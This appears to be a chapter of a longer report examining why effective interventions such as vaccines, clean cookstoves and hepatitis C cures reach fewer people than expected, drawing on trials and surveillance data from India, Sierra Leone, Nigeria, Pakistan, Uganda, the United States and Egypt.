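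WHO interprets a missed first dose as a sign that the family lacks access to vaccination and other health services. This mostly fits where unvaccinated children live. About 53% of un- and under-vaccinated children live in ten countries, among them Nigeria, India, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ethiopia and Pakistan. More than half of zero-dose children live in places affected by conflict or weak government, which have about a third of the world's children. A child there is therefore at least twice as likely as a child elsewhere to get no vaccine.

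Changes from one year to the next also suggest that access matters more than parents' opinions. Sudan's coverage with a first DTP dose rose by 35 percentage points in 2025, in the middle of a war, while Syria's fell by 6. Opinions rarely change that much in a year, whereas vaccinators can lose or regain access to a district in weeks. The estimates are becoming less reliable, though, because countries submitted only 18 national vaccination surveys for this round, compared with 50 in 2024. Some of the swings may partly reflect poor data.

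The 2025 figures mostly predate the effects of recent aid cuts. The Trump administration dismantled the US aid agency, USAID, in early 2025, and the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the country would stop supporting Gavi until it could "re-earn" the public's trust. Gavi sought $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030 and raised about $9 billion, according to Health Policy Watch's *Global Reduction in Unvaccinated Children*. One of its senior officials expects Gavi to save 600,000 fewer lives because of the smaller budget. Dividing the roughly $2.9 billion shortfall by that number gives about $4,800 per life, but the 600,000 is Gavi's own estimate and depends on which programs it cuts.

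Gavi says the gap will mean less money for malaria vaccines, preventive campaigns and emergency stockpiles, among other things, but it plans to spend more in conflict zones. So the cuts may first delay delivery of newer vaccines, and only later increase the number of zero-dose children. WHO's vaccine director, Kate O'Brien, said she was most worried about what was happening to programs in 2026.

### A reliable camp and a bag of lentils

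Even where a clinic exists, it may be shut when a mother arrives, or she may think one shot isn't worth the trip. *Improving immunisation coverage in rural India* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2010) tested how much each problem contributed to the shortfall in 134 villages in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, a poor area where staff at government health posts were often absent. The study randomly assigned villages to get nothing new, a reliable monthly immunisation camp, or the same camp plus a kilogram of lentils for each shot and a set of metal plates for completing the series.

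In the villages without a new program, 6% of children aged one to three were fully vaccinated at the end of the study. Reliable vaccination camps raised this to 18%, and camps that also gave families lentils raised it to 39%. The lentils mostly encouraged families to return for later doses and did little to get more of them to start.

The gifts also made the program cheaper. Fully vaccinating a child cost about $28 in the camps with lentils and $56 in those without, because the nurse's pay for the day was the same however many mothers came. A kilogram of lentils is unlikely to have persuaded parents who believed that vaccines were a plot. The result fits people who have nothing against vaccination but see no urgency about a benefit they can't observe, much like the Indian parents who were disappointed by a packet of sugar and salt.

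Even in the villages with the best results, 61% of children were not fully vaccinated. The trial doesn't show whether larger gifts, nearer camps or more time would have reached them, or whether some of the parents were opposed to vaccination. Almost no children in the area had been fully vaccinated before the trial. In a country with 85% coverage, the same gifts would go mostly to families who would have come anyway, and the cost per additional child vaccinated would be much higher.

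The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a test of how much distance alone limits vaccination. In surveys from 2020 and 2021, about 80% of people in ten low- and middle-income countries said they would take a vaccine, compared with 65% in the United States, though many commentators blamed Africa's low vaccination rates on hesitancy. *Last-mile delivery increases vaccine uptake in Sierra Leone* (Meriggi, Voors and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes a trial involving 150 communities. Mobile teams went to remote villages, talked to leaders and residents, then set up a vaccination point for two or three days. Vaccination rates rose by about 26 percentage points within 48 to 72 hours. People from neighboring settlements also came, more than doubling the number of doses given.

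The cost was $33 per person vaccinated, mostly for transport to the villages. That is expensive for a COVID-19 shot in a young rural population, where the disease killed relatively few people. The paper suggests bringing childhood vaccines and other care on the same trip to spread the transport cost, though the trial did not test this. As in Rajasthan, many residents remained unvaccinated even when a nurse offered free doses in their village. Some were probably away or busy, and the trial's main figure doesn't separate them from people who refused.

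### When people refuse

In 2003 political and religious leaders in Kano, a state in northern Nigeria, and some neighboring states told parents to refuse polio vaccination for their children, saying the vaccine contained substances that caused infertility or HIV. Kano stopped vaccinating for about eleven months and resumed in mid-2004, after accepting vaccine made in Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country. Meanwhile the virus spread from northern Nigeria to about twenty countries that had been free of it. Polio cases in Nigeria rose from 202 in 2002 to 1,122 in 2006.

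The claim about infertility was false, but the distrust had a local history. In 1996 the drug company Pfizer had tested an experimental antibiotic on about 200 children in Kano during a meningitis epidemic. Eleven died, and families later sued, saying nobody had properly asked for their consent. Oral polio vaccine also carries a small real risk, because it contains live, weakened virus that occasionally causes paralysis. Where few people are vaccinated, this virus can regain its strength and spread. Gosnell and colleagues note that by 2012 the vaccine was causing more cases of paralytic polio than the wild virus, because vaccination had made the wild virus so rare.

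The boycott was short, but Nigeria did not record its last case of wild polio until 2016. Refusal of AI's benefits might also fade quickly and still have lasting effects. Routine vaccination in the north was also so weak that fewer than one in ten children in the northwest were fully vaccinated in 2003, and most had missed their other vaccines for reasons unconnected with the polio rumors.

The effect of distrust on vaccination has been measured better in Pakistan. In 2011 the CIA hired a Pakistani doctor to run a sham hepatitis B vaccination drive in Abbottabad, hoping to get DNA from Osama bin Laden's family. The story came out that July, and the Taliban used it to tell parents that vaccinators were spies. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) compared children due for vaccines before and after the disclosure, across districts with different levels of support for Islamist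 parties, because the Taliban's message probably persuaded more parents where that support was stronger. Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39% more in the districts with the strongest support than in those with the weakest.

Because the method compares districts, it would miss a fall that was equal everywhere, so the total damage could be larger. The measured fall may also reflect lost access as well as refusal. Gunmen began killing polio workers in 2012, and a child whose vaccinator is too frightened to come misses the vaccine even if the parents want it. Wild polio is now endemic only in Pakistan and Afghanistan.

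In rich countries, the clearest sign of vaccine refusal is measles, which is so contagious that about 95% of people need two doses to prevent outbreaks. A 1998 paper in *The Lancet* linked the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, and coverage dropped in many rich countries. The journal retracted the paper in 2010, but suspicion of the vaccine persisted. In 2025, the United States had more than 2,000 measles cases, the most in over thirty years, and three people died. Canada lost its measles elimination status that November, and in January 2026 WHO's European office said that the United Kingdom and Spain had lost theirs.

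Measles is also a problem outside rich countries. In 2025, 57 countries had large or disruptive outbreaks, according to a July 2026 release from the WHO and UNICEF. Global first-dose coverage was 84%, two percentage points lower than in 2019, and coverage in Bosnia and Herzegovina fell by 23 points in one year.

### How much each explains

No global survey separates missed children whose parents refused from those whose parents had no real chance to accept, but where the children live allows a rough estimate. Of the 13.5 million zero-dose children, 9.5 million, or about 70%, live in the 57 lower-income countries that Gavi supports, where distance, war and poor services are the likely causes. If refusal accounted for all of the other 4 million, it would explain about 30% of the total.

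That is almost certainly too high for the countries outside Gavi's program. They include Venezuela, where the economy and health system collapsed, and South Africa, where first-dose DTP coverage has fallen 20 points since 2019. The WHO and UNICEF release mentions South Africa when discussing shifting political commitment, structural problems and rising hesitancy, but O'Brien attributed the drop in coverage mostly to the government's finances. However, some parents in Gavi-supported countries refuse vaccines too, for example in Pakistan and northern Nigeria. On balance, refusal probably accounts for well under a third of the children who get no vaccines, and access problems account for most of the rest.

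The balance may be different for children who start and don't finish. In 2025, 7.3 million infants got a first DTP dose but no measles vaccine, so their families had reached a vaccinator at least once. Some will have found the clinic empty the next time, and others will have needed a small incentive to return, like the mothers in Rajasthan who came back for lentils. O'Brien said that in some settings the drop-out was clearly related to false information about measles vaccine. She gave no figure, and the published estimates don't include one.

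About 15.6 million of the nearly 21 million children who missed a first dose of measles vaccine in 2025 live in Gavi-supported countries. Refusal in rich countries therefore accounts for only a small part of the world's unprotected children. Chatbots that answer parents' doubts would address only refusal.

Refusal matters much more within a rich country. In the United States, 92.5% of children starting kindergarten in 2024 had both measles doses, and 3.6% had an exemption from at least one required vaccine, usually for nonmedical reasons. Exemptions could explain at most about half of the 7.5% without both doses. The others may have had missing paperwork, late appointments or no regular doctor, and some of their parents may have had doubts without filing for an exemption. But if all the exempt children had been vaccinated, national coverage could have reached about 96%, just above the level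 that prevents outbreaks.

Refusal is also concentrated in particular communities, which a national average doesn't show. In Gaines County, Texas, where the largest American outbreak of 2025 began, nearly 18% of kindergartners had exemptions. Measles spreads easily in such a community even if vaccination coverage in the rest of the state is well above 95%, so a small number of refusals in one place can do more harm than a larger number spread thinly. Children missed in a remote village in Sierra Leone are just as unprotected, but a mobile team can vaccinate them in three days for about $33 a person, whereas Gaines County already had clinics and vaccine.

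## Clean cookstoves: a laboratory success that households stopped using

A family has to choose to use a cleaner stove at every meal, whereas it has to agree to vaccination only a few times in a child's life. The family also already has a fire and knows how to use it. Laboratory tests can show that a better stove burns less wood and gives off less smoke, and for years governments and charities took this as reason enough to hand out millions of them. When researchers studied the stoves in people's homes, they found that most of the benefit was missing.

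### What the smoke does

About two billion people, a quarter of the world's population, still cook with wood, charcoal, dung, coal or kerosene, according to a June 2026 release from the World Bank and four other agencies. About 970 million of them live in sub-Saharan Africa, where the population has grown faster than access to cleaner fuels. The agencies warn that 1.8 billion people could still be cooking this way in 2030. State of Global Air, which tracks pollution and its health effects, gives a higher estimate of 2.6 billion people relying on solid fuels in 2023.

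The main danger is fine particles, which travel deep into the lungs and enter the blood. They inflame the airways, weaken the immune response and reduce the oxygen that blood can carry. WHO attributes 2.9 million deaths in 2021 to smoke from household fuels, including those of more than 309,000 children under five. About 74% of the total were from heart disease, stroke and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways), which usually take many years to develop. Another 21% were from pneumonia and similar infections.

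These figures come from models that depend on studies showing that people who breathe more smoke fall ill more often. But families that cook with wood also tend to be poorer than families that cook with gas, so poverty may cause some of the illness linked to smoke in these studies. Randomized trials can separate the two effects.

### The lottery in Orissa

In *Up in Smoke*, Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone (2016) followed 2,575 households in 44 villages in Orissa (now Odisha), one of India's poorest states. Gram Vikas, a respected local charity, had already raised the money to subsidize stoves there, so the economists could study a program that would have gone ahead anyway.

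The stove was made mostly of mud, like the traditional one, but it enclosed the flame, had a chimney and held two pots instead of one. It cost about $12.50. Households supplied the mud, their labor and about $0.75, in villages where people spent an average of $12 a month each. Stoves in this price range are most of what aid programs have distributed, and more than 166 million were in use at the time of the study.

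Each village held a public lottery to decide the order in which households got stoves. The first third got them in 2006–07, the next third in 2009–10 and the rest at the end, so the researchers could compare lottery winners with losers for up to four years. Gram Vikas ran training sessions and paid one person in each village to promote correct use and report breakdowns. About 86% of the first group said they had received some training, so lack of instruction doesn't explain much of why households stopped using the stoves.

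To measure smoke exposure, the team tested people's breath for carbon monoxide, a gas produced by incomplete burning. In the first year, the women who did most of the cooking in winning households had 7.5% less carbon monoxide in their breath than those in losing households. By the second year the difference had shrunk to about a third of that, too small to distinguish from zero, and it did not recover. Even the first-year drop was statistically significant only by a lenient standard, so the stoves may never have reduced smoke exposure much.

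The researchers found no improvement in lung function, coughs, birth weight or infant deaths. Three of 30 health measures differed significantly between the groups under the lenient test, about as many as chance would produce, and all three differences were toward worse health. Households burned as much wood per meal as before and, if anything, took slightly longer to cook.

### Cracks, clogged chimneys and the old fire

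The losses built up step by step. Winning the lottery raised the share of households with one of the new stoves by 62 percentage points, but the share with one in good condition rose by only 36 points. Among owners of a stove in good condition, about 60% said they used it properly, which included cleaning it and using both pot openings correctly. Multiplying 36 by 60% gives about 22% of households that had a stove in good condition and said they used it properly.

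Most households kept using the old stove alongside the new one. In the first year, winners cooked about 3.5 more of their 14 weekly meals on a clean stove in good condition than losers did. By the third year, the difference had fallen to 1.8 meals. These figures are averages, and some owners used the new stove for nearly every meal while others never lit it.

Using a cleaner stove for only some meals may do very little for health. *Designing a comprehensive behaviour change intervention* cites models in which one hour a week on a traditional stove can push a household's particle exposure above WHO's interim target of 35 micrograms per cubic meter. If those models are right, a family that cooks a quarter of its meals on a cleaner stove gets much less than a quarter of the benefit.

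The families did repair their stoves. They made about 2.4 more repairs a year than households without the new stove, which made about five, and spent an extra half hour on them. The new stove needed more upkeep because the mud cracked and the chimney clogged, and 74% of the first group reported a crack at some point. Among households that did not build or rebuild a stove, the share saying they weren't interested rose from 7% in the first year to 26% in the fourth, and the share that had destroyed theirs, presumably to make room, rose from 2% to 32%.

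In the fourth year Gram Vikas returned to repair stoves and retrain households, and use rose to its highest level, about four extra meals a week, but breath tests didn't improve. That could mean low use was never the only problem, but the fourth-year breath-test estimate is too imprecise to rule out another drop as large as the first.

Owners' opinions of the stove were much more favorable than its measured results. At the end of the study, 89% said they would recommend it, and more than 60% believed it used less wood, though it did not. Hanna and colleagues suspect that people were being polite. The owners' reasons are still informative. Of those who would recommend the stove, 63% mentioned less smoke and 49% liked having two pots, but only 5% mentioned their own health and 1% their children's.

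### Customers who paid full price

The mud stove that cost its owners 75 cents may have disappointed because it was fragile and many people took one without really wanting it. In *The Effects of Fuel-Efficient Cookstoves on Fuel Use*, Beltramo, Blalock and colleagues avoided both problems in rural Uganda. They sold a factory-made metal stove at its market price of about $16, choosing the model that local households liked best after trying four. In the laboratory, it used 50% less wood than the usual three-stone fire and gave off 51% fewer particles.

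The researchers randomly chose which buyers got their stove first and attached temperature sensors to both the stoves and the cooking fires. During the weeks when staff visited to weigh wood and measure the air, buyers with the new stove used about 12% less wood and had 12% fewer particles in the kitchen. Particle levels were still 14 times the WHO standard of the time.

Even the 12% was mostly due to people behaving differently while observed. Sensors showed that they used the new stove more when observers were around and went back to the fire once the observers left. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that the stove reduced wood use by 1.7% and particles by 0.3%.

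The team had expected one new stove to be too few because local meals often need two pots at once, such as for rice and beans, so it gave every household a second stove as a surprise. After the same adjustment, wood use was only 2.5% below its starting level, and particles may have risen by 18%. That comparison is weaker because everyone got the second stove at the same time, and wet weather could have made the wood smokier.

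According to the sensors and food diaries, cooks simmered beans, rice and unripe bananas over the open fire and used the new stove for sauces and tea. Total cooking time rose, which suggests that the new stove worked partly as an extra burner. This probably made cooking easier, but that was not the benefit the stove's promoters had in mind.

After three and a half years, the metal stoves were in better repair than the mud stoves in Orissa, but people still used them little. So neither fragility nor the low price Orissa households paid can fully explain the low use.

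### What happened when the gas was free

The Household Air Pollution Intervention Network (HAPIN) trial tested how much cleaner cooking can improve health when people actually switch. It enrolled 3,200 pregnant women in Guatemala, India, Peru and Rwanda who cooked mainly with wood or similar fuels. Half received a gas stove with at least two burners, plus free gas until the baby's first birthday.

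*Fidelity and adherence to a liquefied petroleum gas stove and fuel intervention* describes the effort made to keep families cooking with gas. Each household had two cylinders, so that it could cook with one while staff replaced the other. Repairs were free, and staff repeatedly encouraged families to use only gas. Sensors on the old stoves recorded any use, and staff followed up. Families with gas used the old stove on a median of 0.4% of days, compared with 69% in the control group.

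No ordinary program could afford the conditions in HAPIN, but they make it a good test of efficacy. If women and babies weren't healthier under those conditions, better delivery of the same stoves would be unlikely to help.

| Measure | Free gas | Usual cooking | Adjusted difference (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles breathed in pregnancy, median, micrograms per cubic meter | 24.8 | 77.0 | 68% lower (unadjusted) |
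| Fine particles breathed by infants, median, micrograms per cubic meter | 24.2 | 66.0 | 63% lower (unadjusted) |
| Average birth weight | 2,921 g | 2,898 g | 20 g higher (10 g lower to 49 g higher) |
| Severe pneumonia per 100 infants per year | 5.7 | 6.1 | 4% lower (36% lower to 44% higher) |
| Systolic blood pressure of older women in the home, mmHg | 111.5 | 111.9 | 0.6 lower (2.2 lower to 1.1 higher) |

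McCollum, McCracken and colleagues (2024) report the exposure and pneumonia figures, along with no effect on stunted growth, in *Liquefied petroleum gas or biomass cooking and severe infant pneumonia*. Peel, Chang and colleagues (2025) report the blood pressure results in *Liquefied Petroleum Gas or Biomass for Cooking and Effects on Blood Pressure*. Women and babies breathed far less smoke, but none of the trial's four main health outcomes improved by more than chance could explain.

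### What this does to the health claims

The birth weight result is the clearest. Earlier observational studies had linked cooking with solid fuels to babies about 86 grams lighter, well outside the trial's range. *Exposure–response relationships for personal exposure to fine particulate matter* (Balakrishnan, Steenland and colleagues, 2023) used the trial's measurements to estimate that an extra 74.5 micrograms per cubic meter in the mother's exposure was associated with a baby about 15 grams lighter. The trial cut exposure by about 52 micrograms, so this relationship predicts a gain of roughly 10 grams (52 ÷ 74.5 × 15), about a third of one percent of a baby's weight. An effect that small would be hard to detect and would matter little to the baby.

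The trial is less conclusive about pneumonia. There were 85 severe cases in the gas group and 90 in the other, a result compatible with a worthwhile reduction of about a third. But it seems to rule out the halving of child pneumonia that the Global Alliance for Clean Cookstoves, the main organization promoting the stoves, used to cite. It is also hard to reconcile with WHO's statement that household smoke nearly doubles a child's risk of such infections, unless most of the added risk remains after exposure has fallen by almost two-thirds.

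That is possible. The women and babies with gas still breathed about five times the level that WHO now recommends, some of it probably from neighbors' fires. Gas burners also give off nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs. The stoves arrived around the eighteenth week of pregnancy, which may be too late to affect growth. McCollum and colleagues add another explanation. Household smoke seems to be linked more closely to bacteria than to viruses in the nose and throat, and most of the babies had been vaccinated against Hib and the pneumococcus, the two bacteria whose vaccines were slow to reach poor countries. Where those vaccines have already prevented much of the pneumonia that smoke makes worse, a clean stove prevents fewer cases.

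HAPIN provides little evidence about the diseases that account for most of the estimated deaths. Heart disease and chronic lung disease develop over decades, and the trial followed 342 older women for 18 months. Their blood pressure was already fairly normal, at about 113, which left little to improve. Peel and colleagues note that the evidence tying fine particles to heart disease is strong but comes mostly from outdoor air. It would be surprising if a lifetime of kitchen smoke did no harm. But no trial has yet shown that switching adults to gas prevents heart attacks, and a trial long enough to do so would be very expensive.

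An older experiment in Guatemala, known as RESPIRE, had already produced some evidence of this. Its chimney stoves cost $100 to $150, fieldworkers inspected them every week, and women's smoke exposure fell by about 60%. But doctor-diagnosed pneumonia in children did not fall by more than chance could explain, and women's lung function did not improve. Lower smoke exposure makes a health benefit more plausible but does not show that there is one, just as clinical notes can improve without measurably helping patients.

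### Fuel, credit and carbon

Health is only one reason for a better stove. A family that buys its fuel also saves money by burning less. Susanna Berkouwer and Joshua Dean tested a more efficient charcoal stove in Nairobi, Kenya, and found that it paid for itself quickly. Many households still would not pay the full price up front, mostly because they lacked the cash, and an offer of credit raised the amount they were willing to pay.

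A likely reason for the difference from Orissa is that Nairobi households pay for charcoal every week. In the Orissa villages, 83% of households gathered wood and only about a third had ever bought any, so using less wood would have saved women and children time collecting it. That time is valuable (about five hours on a day when someone went out for wood), but a household can't repay a loan with it. The Nairobi stove also replaced another charcoal stove, so cooks had less to relearn.

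In Uganda, a week's free trial followed by four weekly payments raised purchases of the metal stove from 5% to 57% of households, one of the largest effects of any adoption measure in the stove literature. But the families who bought on these terms went back to the open fire when observers left. Credit helped them buy the stove but did not make it suitable for simmering beans.

An Indian government program that began in 2016 gave tens of millions of poor households subsidized gas connections, but many of them bought few refills and went on burning wood. The HAPIN families, who had refills delivered free, almost never burned wood. Gas evidently suits cooks well, since women in four very different countries gave up their fires for it, but many poor families could not keep paying for it or travel for each new cylinder. Counting connections would miss this, just as counting stoves would have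 made Orissa look like a success.

Carbon credits gave stove projects a financial reason to rely on the laboratory figures. A credit certifies that a ton of carbon dioxide was kept out of the atmosphere, and companies can buy credits to offset their own emissions. Stove projects earn them for the wood their stoves are supposed to save. Hanna and colleagues warned that basing credits on engineering tests could be extremely misleading, and later research found that stove credits had overstated the savings. Using the Ugandan figures, a project that claimed the laboratory's 50% when homes saved 12% would overstate its savings about fourfold, or nearly thirtyfold if homes saved only 1.7%. More optimistic assumptions give a project more credits to sell, and the cooks who know that the old fires are still in use have no part in the sale.

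### When was the stove not yet a solution?

People in Orissa got the stove almost free, heard what it was for, tried it and largely gave it up, as we would expect if they had good reason to reject it. Hanna and colleagues think it plausible that most households sensibly decided the barely noticeable benefits weren't worth the extra upkeep, the space and the awkward second pot. They concede that their trial can't prove this, because the results would look the same if people wrongly believed the stove was bad and so didn't maintain it.

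The other trials help to separate these. The Ugandan buyers believed in their stove enough to pay for it, but it replaced little of their use of the old fire. The HAPIN families used theirs almost perfectly, but the trial detected no improvement in their babies' health. So the families in Orissa who ignored the health message probably gave up less health benefit than the charity thought, at least for their infants. How much the women who did the cooking lost is unknown.

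Cheap stoves do suit some households. In a trial of 227 households in Senegal, described by Hanna and colleagues, families were using an improved stove for about 71% of their meals a year later and reported using less fuel. The stove moved cooking outdoors, where smoke matters less. But a stove's performance in one place is a poor guide to how it will perform elsewhere, because cooks differ in the food they make, the fuel they use and the size of their pots.

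Consulting users beforehand is sensible, but it wasn't enough in Uganda, where 85 people had helped choose the stove. They could compare models in a meeting but could not easily predict which stove they would use on an ordinary evening, with beans to simmer and nobody watching. Hanna and colleagues point out that if they had stopped their study after a year, they would have projected the early drop in smoke several years into the future. The temperature sensors in Uganda cost about $16 each, the same as the stove, and a program could fit them in a few dozen homes for a year before ordering thousands of stoves.

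## The hepatitis C cure in the United States and Egypt

The stoves disappointed partly because they did little for the people who used them. The pills for hepatitis C, by contrast, cure more than nine patients in ten, and most people take them for only 8 to 12 weeks. These are the kind of drugs people hope AI will discover, so it matters how many patients they have reached since regulators first approved them in 2013.

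The hepatitis C virus spreads through blood and can damage the liver for decades without symptoms, until the patient develops severe scarring (cirrhosis) or liver cancer. The older treatment, based on the drug interferon, cured 40–65% of patients and was hard to tolerate. The new pills stop the virus from copying itself. According to WHO's *Global hepatitis report 2026* (2026), more than 95% of patients have no detectable virus 12 weeks after finishing them, which counts as a cure. A cure reduces the risk of liver cancer by 85% and of death by 70–75%. Still, 47 million people were living with the virus in 2024, and it killed about 240,000 that year.

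Since the drugs rarely fail, most patients who go uncured must be lost before they take them. Doctors track these losses with a care cascade, which lists the steps from having a disease to being cured and the share of patients lost at each. For hepatitis C the steps are infection, diagnosis, prescription, starting treatment and cure. Diagnosis takes two tests because some people clear the virus without treatment. An antibody test shows whether someone has ever had the virus, and an RNA test shows whether they still have it.

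### A cure for $84,000

The first of the new drugs, sofosbuvir, went on sale in the United States at $84,000 for a course of treatment. About 2.4 million American adults had the virus at the time, so treating them all at that price would have cost about $200 billion. Insurers got discounts but still rationed the drug. Many state Medicaid programs, which insure people on low incomes, paid only for patients whose livers were already badly scarred. Some also required patients to have stopped using drugs and alcohol, or to get the prescription from a specialist.

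Insurers had a financial reason for this. An insurer pays the full cost of a cure at once, but the savings from preventing cancer or a transplant come years later, when the patient may have a different insurer. States have since relaxed many of these rules, and competing drugs have lowered prices. But AASLD (2025), the American association of liver specialists, still lists restrictive insurance rules among the barriers to treatment, along with high costs, stigma and too few providers.

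The best-known measure of the result is *Hepatitis C Virus Clearance Cascade* (Wester, Osinubi and colleagues, 2023), a study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It used the records of Quest Diagnostics, a large commercial laboratory, to follow 1.72 million people who had a positive hepatitis C test between 2013 and 2021. About 88% of them had an RNA test, which found the virus in 1.04 million people. By the end of 2022, only 34% of those infected had a later test showing that the virus was gone.

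That figure could be too low, because some patients had their final test at another laboratory or never came back for it. It could also be too high, because it includes people who cleared the virus without treatment and leaves out about 199,000 who never had the RNA test. If those 199,000 had the virus as often as the people who were tested, the share cured would be about 30%.

Insurance made a large difference. The share cured was 45% for patients on Medicare (the public program mainly for people over 65), 40% for those with commercial insurance, 31% for those on Medicaid, and 23% in a group of mostly self-paying patients. But even among commercially insured patients aged 60 or over, who had the highest cure rate in the data, only 49% had evidence of a cure. Price and insurance rules therefore can't fully explain the low cure rates, unless a great many cured patients skipped the final test.

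Cure rates varied just as much by state, from 10% in West Virginia to 51% in Connecticut, according to *State-Specific Hepatitis C Virus Clearance Cascades*, a later CDC analysis of the same kind. New infections roughly doubled between 2013 and 2022, mainly because of injection drug use. Adults aged 20 to 39 had the lowest cure rate of any adult age group in the national study, at 24%, so the virus was probably spreading fastest among the people least likely to get treatment.

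None of these figures include people who have never been tested. About 40% of infected Americans don't know they have the virus, according to AASLD. Combining this with the CDC result gives a rough estimate of the overall cure rate. Of every 100 people diagnosed, 34 were cured and 66 were not. If those 66 are the 60% of infected people who know their status, another 44 are infected without knowing it. That means 34 of 144 people, or about 24%, were cured.

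### Egypt's waiting list

Egypt's hepatitis C epidemic began with a public health campaign against schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms. Health workers gave mass injections from the 1950s to the 1980s, and poorly sterilized needles spread the virus. By 2008 one in ten Egyptians aged 15 to 59 had a chronic infection, and in 2015 the virus caused about 40,000 deaths, 7.6% of the national total. *Egypt's Ambitious Strategy to Eliminate Hepatitis C Virus* (Hassanin, Kamel and colleagues, 2021) reports that by the end of 2011 only 2.8% of patients had started the old treatment and 1.7% were cured.

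Gilead, the American company that owned sofosbuvir, applied for patents on the drug in Egypt, but the government refused them. In 2014 the two sides agreed on a price of $900 a course, about 1% of the American price. Egyptian companies then began making the drug. *Pathways to ensure universal and affordable access to hepatitis C treatment* credits the government's refusal of the patents, while WHO says that companies in Egypt and India got permission in return for royalties. The price of a complete course of sofosbuvir with a second drug fell from $1,650 in early 2015 to $85 in 2018, about a thousandth of the original American price.

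At first Egypt rationed treatment much as American states did. It put patients with advanced liver scarring first, so each patient needed a biopsy, and the biopsies caused a backlog. Once supplies improved, the government dropped the rule and opened treatment to everyone with the virus. More than 500,000 people signed up in the first month after an online registration site opened in September 2014. Egypt treated 1.6 million people in about three years, more than the United States and Europe combined in that time, according to the CDA Foundation's *Why Egypt Is at the Forefront of Hepatitis C Treatment*.

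Once the price of treatment fell, diagnosis replaced it as the main constraint. By late 2017, fewer than 5,000 new patients were coming forward each month, but Egypt needed to treat about 30,000 a month to eliminate the disease by 2030. Imam Waked, one of the doctors who led the program, told Exemplars in Global Health that nearly everyone who knew they were infected had been treated, and that about 2.5 million people did not know they were infected.

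### Fifty million people in seven months

The government responded by offering a test to every adult in the country. *Screening and Treatment Program to Eliminate Hepatitis C in Egypt* (Waked, Esmat and colleagues, 2020) reports that 49.6 million people took part between October 2018 and April 2019, or 79% of the 62.5 million adults. They took part voluntarily and without reward.

Each of the campaign's three phases had at least 5,800 teams of a doctor, a nurse and someone to enter data. The teams worked twelve hours a day, seven days a week, in hospitals, clinics and youth centers, and mobile teams went to mosques, churches, football stadiums and train stations. A finger-prick test gave a result within 20 minutes. Anyone who tested positive left with an appointment at a nearby treatment center, and a call center phoned people who missed theirs. Patients usually received their pills about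 ten days after the first test.

The antibody test was positive for 2.2 million people. Waked and colleagues have full records for 1.5 million of them, and 1.15 million of those still had the virus. Of these, 92% started treatment. More than half of the rest told the call center they were getting private treatment or planned to. Among patients whose final result was known, 98.8% were cured, though 17% of those due for the final test had no result.

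The testing and treatment cost $207 million, or about $131 for each person cured. In Egypt, finding a patient cost about $85, more than the roughly $44 it cost to treat one. The $131 is based on the assumption that everyone with a confirmed infection got treatment. If one in ten did not, the cost per cure would be about $140 with the same figures.

Egypt has treated over 4 million people since 2014. WHO's report gives 5.5 million by the end of 2020, but the lower figure fits better with the 2.4 million people the program had treated by September 2018 and the roughly 1.6 million more it found through the campaign. The share of Egyptians with the virus fell from about 6% in 2015 to under 0.5% in 2021, according to *Hepatitis C Elimination in Egypt*. In 2023, Egypt became the first country to reach WHO's "gold tier" on the path to eliminating hepatitis C. This recognizes that a country has the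 testing and treatment in place to meet the targets for 2030. It doesn't certify that the disease is gone, although Egypt's health minister had more or less announced that in 2020.

### The two cascades compared

The table estimates what happened to every 100 people with the virus.

| Step | United States, 2013–2022 | Egypt, 2018–2019 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 100 | 100 |
| Diagnosed | 69 | 79 |
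| Prescribed and started treatment | about 25 | 73 |
| Cured | 24 | 60 to 72 |

Both columns are rough. The American figures come from the calculation above. Laboratory records don't include prescriptions, so the number who started treatment is estimated from the number cured. The Egyptian figures assume that adults who weren't screened were infected as often as those who were, and that everyone with a positive first test returned for the second. Some did not, so the true figures are probably lower. But the Egyptian column also excludes the 2.4 million people Egypt had already treated. The lower figure for cures counts every missing final result as a failure.

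The two countries differed most in how many diagnosed people went on to be treated. The United States had diagnosed 69 of every 100 infected people, close to Egypt's 79, but only about a third of diagnosed Americans were cured. Diagnosing every infected American, with nothing else changed, would have raised the share cured from 24% to 34%, while treating everyone already diagnosed would have raised it to about 66%. A better test, including one that used AI to find likely patients in medical records, would therefore have led to far fewer cures in the United States than treating the people already diagnosed.

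The order was different in Egypt. Cheap drugs and free treatment were enough to reach the first 2.4 million patients, who mostly knew that they were ill, but finding the next 1.6 million required mass testing. Few patients in either phase seem to have refused treatment. The main obstacle was that people did not know they were infected, which they could learn only from a test, not from publicity about the drug.

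### What Egypt had that others may lack

Egypt's government had unusually strong reasons to act. One adult in ten was infected in 2008, so most people probably knew someone with the disease, and some employers refused to hire people who tested positive. Waked and colleagues think the resulting public pressure led politicians to pay for treatment. A new president took office in 2014, and his administration saw fighting the disease as a way to unite the country after two uprisings. The World Bank (2024) says its comparison of treatment with inaction also helped persuade the government.

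Estimates differ on whether Egypt's elimination program would save money by 2030. In the model behind the decision, elimination cost an extra $530 million and saved the health budget $60 million a year from 2023 to 2030. Those savings total $480 million, slightly less than the cost. WHO cites other studies in which the program saves money by 2029. Either way, Egypt was paying mainly to help people live longer, and the savings made the program affordable.

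Egypt also had systems that had taken years to build. It had set up a national hepatitis committee in 2006 and a network of treatment centers linked by a shared database, and its electoral register listed every adult. A single body did all the buying, which lowered the price of the antibody test to $0.58.

High prevalence also made each case cheaper to find. About 3% of the Egyptians tested had the virus, compared with about 1% of American adults, so an American campaign would have to test about three times as many people to find each case. Egypt spent under $2 on each person screened. At that rate, finding one case at American prevalence would cost about $180. American staff and tests cost far more than Egyptian ones, but even many times that amount would be small next to the drug's $84,000 price.

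The stronger objection is that the two epidemics differ. Most infected Egyptians caught the virus years ago from medical care and could be found at a mosque or a clinic. Many newly infected Americans inject drugs, have no insurance or are in prison, and can catch the virus again after a cure. Hassanin and colleagues list transmission through injected drugs among the problems that Egypt's program had not properly addressed.

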